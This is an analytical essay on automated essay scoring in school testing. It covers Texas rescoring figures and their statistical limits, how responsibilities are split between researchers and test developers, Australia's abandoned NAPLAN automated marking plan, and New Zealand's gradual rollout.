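In 2025, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35 per cent received higher scores. The year before, it submitted more than 4,600 answers, and about 43 per cent received higher scores. The 2024 total is larger than the state's count of reading requests for all of Texas that spring, so the two counts must cover different things. The superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, called two such years a pattern. She did not necessarily want to abandon the scoring engine, but she wanted changes that would give districts and families confidence in it.

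At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 rescored tests, and seven students went from failing English to passing. As a result, some avoided a remedial class, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, objected that the state's school ratings allow no margin of error for the test scores, which are "treated as definitive, absolute, fully representative numbers."

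The Texas Education Agency replied to Rinehart that people sometimes disagree about writing, that districts mostly contest scores they expect to change, and that they contest human scores too. Its spokesman told Menchaca that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, so the extra cost would be at most about $6 per test. Whether hand scoring is worth that depends on how many wrong scores it would prevent, which cannot be estimated from the rescoring figures.

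### Why the figures do not give an error rate

Even unbiased scoring will produce many successful requests if scores can only go up. Suppose an essay deserves 5 points out of 10. Any qualified scorer gives it a 5 half the time, a 4 a quarter of the time and a 6 a quarter of the time. The chance that a new score is higher than the original one is

0.25 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.31.

The new score would be lower just as often, but the student would keep the original. If a school can recognise the essays that got a 4 and submits only those for rescoring, 75 per cent will get a higher score. Districts' success rates of 20 to 40 per cent are therefore weak evidence that the scoring engine is at fault.

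The state's preferred figure is no better as an error rate. According to Bot Mutiny, fewer than 0.5 per cent of all written answers on the reading tests received a new score. But rescoring was requested for at most about 2 per cent of the tests, so using this figure as an error rate assumes that nearly every uncontested answer was scored correctly.

The engine had first assigned 58 per cent of the scores that the state raised in 2026, and people had assigned the other 42 per cent. Headlines about computer grading can make this look like evidence against the engine. But if the engine alone scored about 72 per cent of all answers, as it did in 2024, then the state raised human scores nearly twice as often in proportion to their number:

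(42 ÷ 28) ÷ (58 ÷ 72) = 1.9.

This does not show that people were less accurate, because they scored most of the answers the engine found difficult. The comparison also depends on which scores the districts contested, and the state has not published that breakdown. The following table shows how much it matters, assuming one score per request:

| Share of contested scores that the engine first assigned | Engine scores raised | Human scores raised |
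|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 17% |
| 58% | 21% | 21% |
| 72% | 17% | 31% |

All three rows fit the published totals. In the top row, the engine looks worse than people, and in the bottom row it looks much better. When districts that sued the state pointed to the high rate of raised scores, the judge made the related point that a rescore can show that two scorers disagreed, but not necessarily which was right.

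### What happened in grade 3?

The grade 3 results from 2025 are harder to dismiss. Of the roughly 450 tests that Dallas submitted for rescoring, about 85 per cent received higher scores, and nearly 40 per cent gained at least four points out of ten. Across the state, scores rose on about 70 per cent of the contested grade 3 tests.

Under the rubric, a small disagreement about an essay can lead to a large change in its score. An essay that gets no points for ideas also gets none for conventions, according to the Texas Education Agency, and the final score is either the sum of two ratings or twice an expert's rating. If an essay scored 0 and an expert then gives it one point for ideas and one for conventions, that rating of 2 is doubled and the final score becomes 4.

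This could explain the size of the increases, but not why they were so common in grade 3. One possible cause is the unchecked automatic zeros, which in spring 2024 were more common in grade 3 than overall. The state could test this by publishing how many of the raised scores were originally zeros, and how many of those zeros were automatic.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

For each question, the state should publish the number of contested scores, separated by whether an engine or a person first assigned them. It should also report how many new scores were higher, equal and lower, even though students keep the original when the new one is lower. If increases greatly outnumber decreases, districts may have been good at identifying scores that were too low, or the original scoring may have been too harsh.

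Only a random sample can distinguish between these explanations. Texas already has most of what it needs, because its random check includes independent human scores. The state could take 5,000 essays from that check and ask a panel of experts to score them without seeing either original score. If the engine's score was wrong on 15 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. The panel's scores could also be used to calculate the human raters' error rate on the same essays. The automatic zeros, which the random check leaves out, would need their own sample.

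The automatic rescores offer more evidence. In January 2026, the Texas Education Agency (2026) gave districts a report comparing the original and new scores of the essays it had rescored automatically. A fixed rule selected these essays, so the results do not depend on which districts complained. However, every student in the group was just below a performance level, so the group probably includes more scores that were too low than too high.

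### What happens when only some schools ask

A few extra points can change a school's A-to-F rating. In 2026, Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests for rescoring, and 34 per cent received higher scores. District officials estimated that these changes and the automatic rescores raised four schools from a C to a B and one from a D to a C before the ratings became public. At $50 for each unsuccessful request, the district would have paid about $170,000.

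Corrections must also be made before the state's data verification period ends, because later changes are not included in the final reports for school ratings. In 2025, Arlington's 4,370 requests were not reflected in the ratings because of what the district described as a problem at the state agency, according to the Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025). The district appealed, saying that five of its schools received lower ratings than they deserved.

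Ratings can also change after a rescore for reasons unrelated to these requests or to the engine. In September 2026, nine schools and five districts got better ratings after the state reviewed answers that consisted of a number, a word or a short phrase. Menchaca (2026) reported in *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* that the engine had scored none of these answers. The review gave credit to about 27,200 students, roughly twice as many as the requests did, and the state updated the ratings without waiting for appeals.

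Only about 250 of the state's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks submitted requests in 2026. Suppose two schools have equally good writers, and scoring varies as in the example of the essay worth 5 points. If one school contests every essay and the other contests none, the first school's average will rise by 0.375 points because rescoring cannot lower a score. The state would then rate that school higher only because it asked for rescoring.

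Families face the same problem. The principal of the Dallas high school said that parents there, most of whom have low incomes, were unlikely to risk $50 on a request. Their children's chance of a rescore therefore depends on whether the district pays.

Automatic rescoring reduces this unfairness. Since December 2025, the state has had people rescore reading test essays for free when a student is within one point of the next performance level. A state law, House Bill 8, requires automatic hand rescoring of certain reading tests from the 2027–28 school year, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*. But a student who is two points short still needs someone to request rescoring, and at least one district used its requests for these students. Pass rates will also tend to rise, because the rule corrects harsh scores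 that made students narrowly fail but not generous scores that let others narrowly pass.

The state could use rescoring requests as a warning instead of relying on them to correct every mistake. When rescoring raises the scores of 70 per cent of the contested tests in one grade, the state should draw a random sample of that grade's essays and find out why. If the sample reveals a fault in how the engine scored a certain kind of essay, the state should rescore every essay of that kind at its own expense, including those from districts that never requested it.

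## Organising the work between researchers and test developers

A testing programme can correct a faulty scoring engine only if somebody has the job of looking for faults and the authority to act on them. Madnani and Cahill explain whom researchers should consult, but they do not say who decides when the parties disagree. The following table shows one workable way to divide these responsibilities at a company that scores essays for a state.

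| Step | Who prepares the evidence | Who decides | Who can stop it | Document handed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define what the engine must score | Subject-matter experts, with researchers and teachers | Director of the test | Subject-matter experts | Construct description |
| Collect human scores | Supervisors of the raters | Subject-matter experts | Psychometricians | Rating report |
| Build and test the engine | Researchers build it, and psychometricians who did not build it test it | Psychometricians | Subject-matter experts | Evaluation report |
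| Launch | Everyone above, plus the owner of the software | State agency | Psychometricians, subject-matter experts or software owner | Launch decision |
| Monitor live scoring | Rater supervisors and psychometricians | Director of the test | Whoever is on duty, by holding back scores | Monitoring plan |
| Change the engine | Researchers and software owner | Psychometricians | Software owner | Change log |

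The construct description should include the raters' instructions for unusual answers and name any part of the rubric that the engine will probably miss. The record of the launch decision should list every limit the engine failed to meet, who accepted each failure, and why. A later reviewer can then tell whether somebody considered a problem with one group of students or overlooked it.

The business unit can end a project by refusing to pay for it, but it cannot overrule a decision to stop one. Everyone else's power to stop a project also needs limits. A subject-matter expert may block a launch because the engine does not assess argument, but not because she dislikes machine scoring. Otherwise one opponent could block every engine, and managers would soon find ways to avoid consulting anyone.

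### Adding an engine to an existing test

In the first of Madnani and Cahill's hypothetical cases, a business unit wants to save money on a test that people already score. It asks the researchers how much work a scoring engine would take, and the researchers judge whether software can score that type of question. Subject-matter experts have to join at this point.

Suppose an academic English test has 40,000 test takers a year, and the experts join late. The researchers take 5,000 scored essays and build an engine whose scores agree well with the raters' scores. Then they learn that raters pass memorised essays to a supervisor, who scores them separately. None of those essays were among the 5,000, and the engine gives them high scores. The researchers have to find such essays, retrain the engine and repeat the evaluation.

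Psychometricians must join the project before anyone collects human scores. Otherwise, the company may keep only the average of two ratings, and they won't be able to estimate rater error. The manager of the human raters needs to join before the company cuts the raters' contracts, because the programme will still need people for monitoring and emergencies. Universities that use the scores should hear about the change to automated scoring before the launch, while they can still ask for evidence about applicants near their required score.

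When researchers propose the engine themselves, the business unit is more likely to join late, and may then be the first to notice that the test is too small. The company would pay for monitoring every year, and Madnani and Cahill warn that a small test may never produce enough responses to make monitoring useful at a reasonable cost. Suppose the engine normally gives the same score as a rater on 75 per cent of essays. With 40,000 test takers, staff can estimate this figure to within about 1.3 percentage points from a random tenth of the essays, so they would notice a fall to 70 per cent. With 2,000 test takers, a tenth is only 200 essays and the margin is about 6 points, so the same fall could be due to chance.

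### Designing a new test with an engine

A new test gives the parties more freedom, because they can still change the questions. Suppose a company plans a task in which students listen to a lecture and summarise the speaker's argument. The researchers have good software for scoring the language of the summaries, but their method for checking the argument is still experimental. Madnani and Cahill want researchers to tell the business unit about such limits as quickly as possible, so that it can budget and schedule for them. The company might then plan to have people score the argument for the first two years.

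Managers will be tempted to drop the argument criterion from the rubric if the researchers join after the company has promised results within three days. If the experts join after the researchers have chosen the task, the test may ask only for what the engine scores well, such as a list of facts from the lecture.

A new test has no stock of old essays, so the company's first trial must supply the training essays, the double ratings and enough students from each group. Psychometricians therefore need to help plan the trial. Madnani and Cahill see no reason for a lighter final evaluation, since a new test can be as unfair or inaccurate as an old one.

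### A shared report and a separate launch decision

Researchers, psychometricians and managers can easily argue from different figures. In 2017, Madnani, Cahill and three colleagues proposed RSMTool, a free, open-source program that evaluates an engine's scores. It reports the usual measures of agreement with human raters and the engine's performance for each group of test takers in the data. A state agency can run the program on its contractor's scores instead of relying on the contractor's summary. The agency can check performance by group only if someone has recorded each test taker's group and the rules allow evaluators to use that information. Subject-matter experts still have to read essays, because the program only compares scores.

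Test developers need more than a good evaluation report to decide whether to launch an engine. *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice* (Rotou & Rupp, 2020), an ETS research report, describes how evaluators judge an engine's "deployability" in a large-scale test. Evaluators consider the statistics and their limits, as well as the engine's purpose, the test's design, the quality of the human scores, and how developers collected the training and evaluation data. The same result can therefore lead to different decisions. A quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.72 might be enough for an engine that only checks human scores on one task out of ten, but it would be weak support for an engine that alone scores the only essay in an admissions test.

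Rotou and Rupp add that evaluators need professional judgement and an understanding of risk and business metrics. This is realistic, since test developers have to consider what a scoring engine costs before they launch it. But if the same people weigh accuracy and savings together, readers may not be able to tell whether they approved the engine because the evidence was good or because the savings were large. Psychometricians should therefore finish and sign the evaluation report before managers add the financial case.

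### Why the software needs its own owner

Madnani, Cahill and Loukina, in their chapter of Yaneva and von Davier's book, distinguish between the software that trains a scoring engine, the software that evaluates it and the application that scores live responses. Different teams may maintain them, although all three depend on the same components, such as a grammar checker or a speech recogniser. Some components need updating only every few years, while others need it when the test adds questions or attracts a different population.

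Suppose the live application gets a new spelling checker and the training software keeps the old one. In a typical essay, the old checker finds two errors per 100 words and the new one finds three. If the scoring formula takes off 0.3 points for each error per 100 words, a typical essay will score 0.3 points lower, although neither the students nor the formula has changed. The evaluation report will still show excellent results, because the researchers produced it with the old checker.

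Researchers may not notice this kind of fault because their own software works. A software owner can have both systems score the same few hundred essays before every release and block the release if any score differs unexpectedly. The owner also keeps the change log. After any update, psychometricians must recheck that the scores are accurate, valid and fair.

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has its scoring software reviewed separately from the scores it produces. Dong and Darr reviewed the scores, and NZQA commissioned a technology firm, ClearPoint, to examine the software's design, safeguards, testing and documentation. In August 2026, ClearPoint found that NZQA had dealt with most of the firm's earlier recommendations. It also listed areas to develop, ideally before NZQA uses the system for more models or more rounds of testing.

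### The Australian plan for NAPLAN

Australia nearly used an automated scoring engine for its national school tests. The National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy (NAPLAN) tests students in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9. In the mid-2010s, human markers took several months each year to mark about 900,000 pieces of writing. The Australian Curriculum, Assessment and Reporting Authority (ACARA), which oversees the tests, wanted schools to get their results within three weeks.

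ACARA began with a pilot. It gave four companies 1,014 persuasive essays with teachers' scores, then had their engines score another 339, all on one topic. In 2015, it reported that the engines agreed with teachers at least as well as two teachers agreed with each other.

*NAPLAN Online Automated Scoring Research Program*, by Lazendic, Justus and Rabinowitz, describes the larger study that followed. Students wrote 11,674 essays in response to 12 questions, eight persuasive and four narrative. For the first four questions, two groups of experienced markers and a third group of senior markers scored every essay independently. The company Pacific Metrics trained its engine, CRASE, on the senior markers' scores for some of the essays. About a third of the essays on each question were kept for a final test. For the other eight questions, two groups marked the essays, and ACARA had their scores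 reviewed and corrected before training.

NAPLAN's rubric has ten criteria, including audience, ideas, paragraphing and spelling. The researchers applied three limits to each criterion on each question:

| Limit | First four questions | Other eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized mean difference below 0.15 | 39 of 40 passed | 78 of 80 passed |
| Exact agreement at most 5 percentage points below that between people | 37 of 40 | 67 of 80 |
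| QWK at most 0.10 below that between people | 39 of 40 | 74 of 80 |

Lazendic and colleagues concluded that the engine was as consistent as very experienced markers on 11 of the 12 questions. This was a demanding comparison, since up to 30 per cent of markers in a normal year are new to the work. The exception was a narrative question that human markers had also found difficult to mark. But only three of the 12 questions passed every limit on all ten criteria. Paragraphing was a recurring problem. On one narrative question, QWK for paragraphing was 0.58 between the engine and the senior markers, compared with 0.72 between human markers.

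The smaller samples probably contributed to the weaker results on the last eight questions. Each of these questions had only 606 to 711 essays, which the researchers divided between training, validation and the final test, so some scores had few examples. ACARA raised the sample for its next trial to 1,000 essays per question.

The researchers also tried to trick the engine. They altered 46 essays in ways that might earn undeserved points. On 11 of them, the engine's score rose by more than the normal variation in marking. Human markers' scores rose by that much on 10 essays, only five of which were among the engine's 11. In some short, well-written essays, repeating paragraphs raised the engine's score but not the human one. The test was slightly too easy for the engine, because some altered essays were also in its training set.

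### The objections and the ministers' decision

RMIT ABC Fact Check's *Can a computer mark NAPLAN essays better than a teacher?* (2017) reported that, by that November, education ministers had agreed in principle to have both an engine and a person score every online essay in 2018. If the engine performed well, ACARA would recommend that ministers consider making it the main marker, with people checking 10 per cent of the essays.

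The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union that opposed computer marking, had commissioned a review from Les Perelman. In *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), he argued that the 2015 pilot could not justify any use of an engine, even alongside a human marker. The sample was small and came from schools that were convenient to test, the pilot included no stories, and nobody had checked whether the engines treated language groups alike. He was also suspicious of the finding that an engine had apparently matched teachers' scores for audience and ideas without taking the essay question into account. If so, it may have predicted those scores from general signs of good writing.

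The larger study addressed several of these objections by including stories, setting separate questions for younger and older students, and using a broader sample, though that sample left out very remote schools. It did not address the objection about fairness to groups. Lazendic and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were too small to check this and called for another study, preferably with essays from the real test.

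Other experts disagreed about whether an engine was suitable. John Hattie, an education researcher at the University of Melbourne, told RMIT ABC Fact Check that automated marking was "stunningly successful" and that its only problem was publicity. An information technology professor at the University of Sydney objected that no algorithm could judge an attempt to convince a reader, and predicted that students would write in a more standardised way. Stanley Rabinowitz, who ran ACARA's assessment work and co-wrote the larger study, agreed that the engine did not understand essays but thought it could still imitate the rules that people apply.

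In December 2017, the education ministers decided not to use automated scoring for NAPLAN writing. According to the NSW Teachers Federation's *Robo-Marking offline…for now* (2018), their chair announced the decision in late January 2018 and said that further research would inform any change. iTnews' *Govts dump NAPLAN robo marking plans* attributes the decision to pressure from teachers' groups.

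People still mark the writing. Victoria's curriculum authority (VCAA) planned to recruit markers from October 2026 for about 300,000 scripts in the 2027 test, according to its *Writing marker information*. ACARA hoped to remove the delay in results, but a shorter delay remains. In March 2026, ACARA (2026) promised schools preliminary results by the end of April in every subject except writing, which takes longer to mark. Writing results would follow from June.

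### Would earlier involvement have changed the decision?

The NAPLAN study was already close to the collaboration that Madnani and Cahill recommend. ACARA's staff, who knew the construct and the rubric, worked with psychometricians and the company's researchers. Teachers had a much smaller role. According to RMIT ABC Fact Check, English teachers' associations reviewed the 2015 evaluation, but the pilot was over by then and they could not change its design.

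Teachers might have asked for different evidence, because schools use the ten criterion scores to plan lessons. Victoria's guide, for example, includes advice on how to respond if most of a class gets only one point for character and setting. Lazendic and colleagues found that the engine's ten scores were more closely correlated with one another than the human markers' scores were. They considered this acceptable because it did not materially affect the distribution of total scores. But it could mean that the engine is worse than human markers at distinguishing a weakness in character from a weakness in spelling, which would matter to a teacher planning lessons.

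Earlier involvement would therefore probably have improved the study. Linguists and community representatives could have insisted on enough essays from each language group, and teachers could have asked for a closer look at the separate criteria. ACARA might also have proposed starting smaller, with the engine scoring the 2018 essays for research and only human scores counting.

Early involvement is less likely to have won over the opponents. Someone who believes that students should write for a human reader will not change their mind because of a better sample. The Teachers Federation was also fighting the move to online tests, which it thought schools were not ready for, so the scoring engine was part of a larger dispute. At most, early involvement could have separated the objections that could be answered with evidence from those that ministers had to settle.

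New Zealand introduced automated scoring more gradually. NZQA tried it on more than 36,000 writing assessments in 2024 before using it in live marking the next year. It put the current model into live use in 2026 only after an outside review of its scores. In their second review, that August, Dong and Darr found no substantial differences in agreement by gender, ethnicity or socio-economic group. They suggested adding a random sample to the difficult answers that people check. A teachers' union was still warning about the risks of AI marking that September, according to the Otago Daily Times' *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*. A careful launch can go ahead without everyone's agreement, but someone has to take responsibility for that decision.

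### Four proposals for the research field

Madnani and Cahill ended their paper with four proposals, which have had uneven success.

They wanted conference organisers to add industry tracks with published papers, and panels where company staff and academics discuss practical problems. Large NLP conferences such as ACL and EMNLP now have industry tracks. The measurement profession went further in October 2025, when the National Council on Measurement in Education held its first conference on AI and published the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence in Measurement and Education Conference (AIME-Con)* (2025). The conference's three chairs came from a university, a scientists' organisation and Cambium Assessment, the contractor that scores the Texas tests. Madnani, by then at Duolingo, chaired the proceedings. Papers dealt with practical problems such as how to flag responses that an engine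 is likely to score wrongly. But none of the organisers and reviewers listed in the volume of session papers came from a primary or secondary school or a teachers' organisation.

The second proposal was that competition organisers should explain the test behind the data and add details about the writers. The PERSUADE essays come with such details, which is an improvement. The US government's 2023 competition for engines that score mathematics answers went further by asking for interpretability as well as accuracy, though no entry met its criteria. Researchers may need several rounds to learn how to meet such requirements, and many still report a single agreement figure on the same older essays.

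Companies were to share more of what they learn when they turn research into products, and to offer internships. Much more is now available to read, including the Texas agency's detailed study of its live scoring. In a Pearson paper in the conference proceedings, Barber, Hemenway and Wolfe tested four ways of choosing which essays people should score first, so that an engine needs fewer scored essays. They used eight questions from a large American school test and between 32 and 1,024 training essays. The methods gave modest improvements, and only on questions where raters agreed poorly. Carefully adjusting the training settings saved more human scoring, even with essays chosen at random. A company could try adjusting these settings before it pays for more ratings.

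Finally, Madnani and Cahill asked university teachers to send students to industry panels and internships. This proposal is the hardest to assess because there is little public record of such visits.

All four proposals would help researchers learn how real tests work, but none would give teachers, human raters or test takers a part in the decisions. The proposals would not have prevented the dispute in Australia, where researchers and test developers were already working together.

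### Confidential data, deadlines and interested evaluators

Companies have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Students' essays are private, questions lose their value if they leak, and a coach could exploit a full list of features. CRASE used 26 features to score NAPLAN essays, but their exact nature was commercially confidential. The public could learn how well the engine agreed with markers, but could not judge whether its features suited the rubric. An agency can reduce the problem by letting outside experts inspect the engine under a confidentiality agreement and publish their conclusions. It can also release essays on questions it no longer uses.

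A company that lets researchers test its engine puts itself at a disadvantage. Perelman took all his examples of grammar-checking mistakes from ETS's e-rater, because other companies no longer gave academic researchers access. A reader could wrongly conclude that e-rater was the worst engine, when it was just the only one he could test. If an agency required the same access from every bidder, companies would have less reason to hide their engines.

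Deadlines are harder to avoid because schools cannot postpone a national test to give researchers more time. ACARA expected to publish the results of its larger study in November 2017, and the ministers made their decision in December, which left critics little time to examine the new evidence. A programme can set a date by which the evaluation must be public and reserve enough human raters to mark the test if automated scoring fails. ACARA had people ready to mark every essay in 2018, so it could have waited another year without disrupting the test.

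Evaluators who work for the vendor know the engine and its data better than anyone else and often find faults that an outsider would miss, but they also have an interest in the result. Pacific Metrics, which supplied the NAPLAN engine, carried out most of the statistical analyses in the larger study. ACARA described the advisory group that had reviewed its pilot as independent, but RMIT ABC Fact Check's list of members includes Goran Lazendic, an ACARA manager and the first author of the larger study. Most of the other members were university professors. These ties made the results easier to dismiss, though they don't show that the results were wrong.

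Critics can have interests too. The union commissioned Perelman, for example. Publishing the data lets readers check both sides' claims. In the American study by Shermis and Hamner, an agreement with the companies barred the researchers from testing statistically whether engine and human scores differed. The researchers later released the raw scores for seven of the nine engines, so others could analyse them. An agency could require such a release in the contract and, before anyone sees the scores, set the limits an engine must meet to pass.
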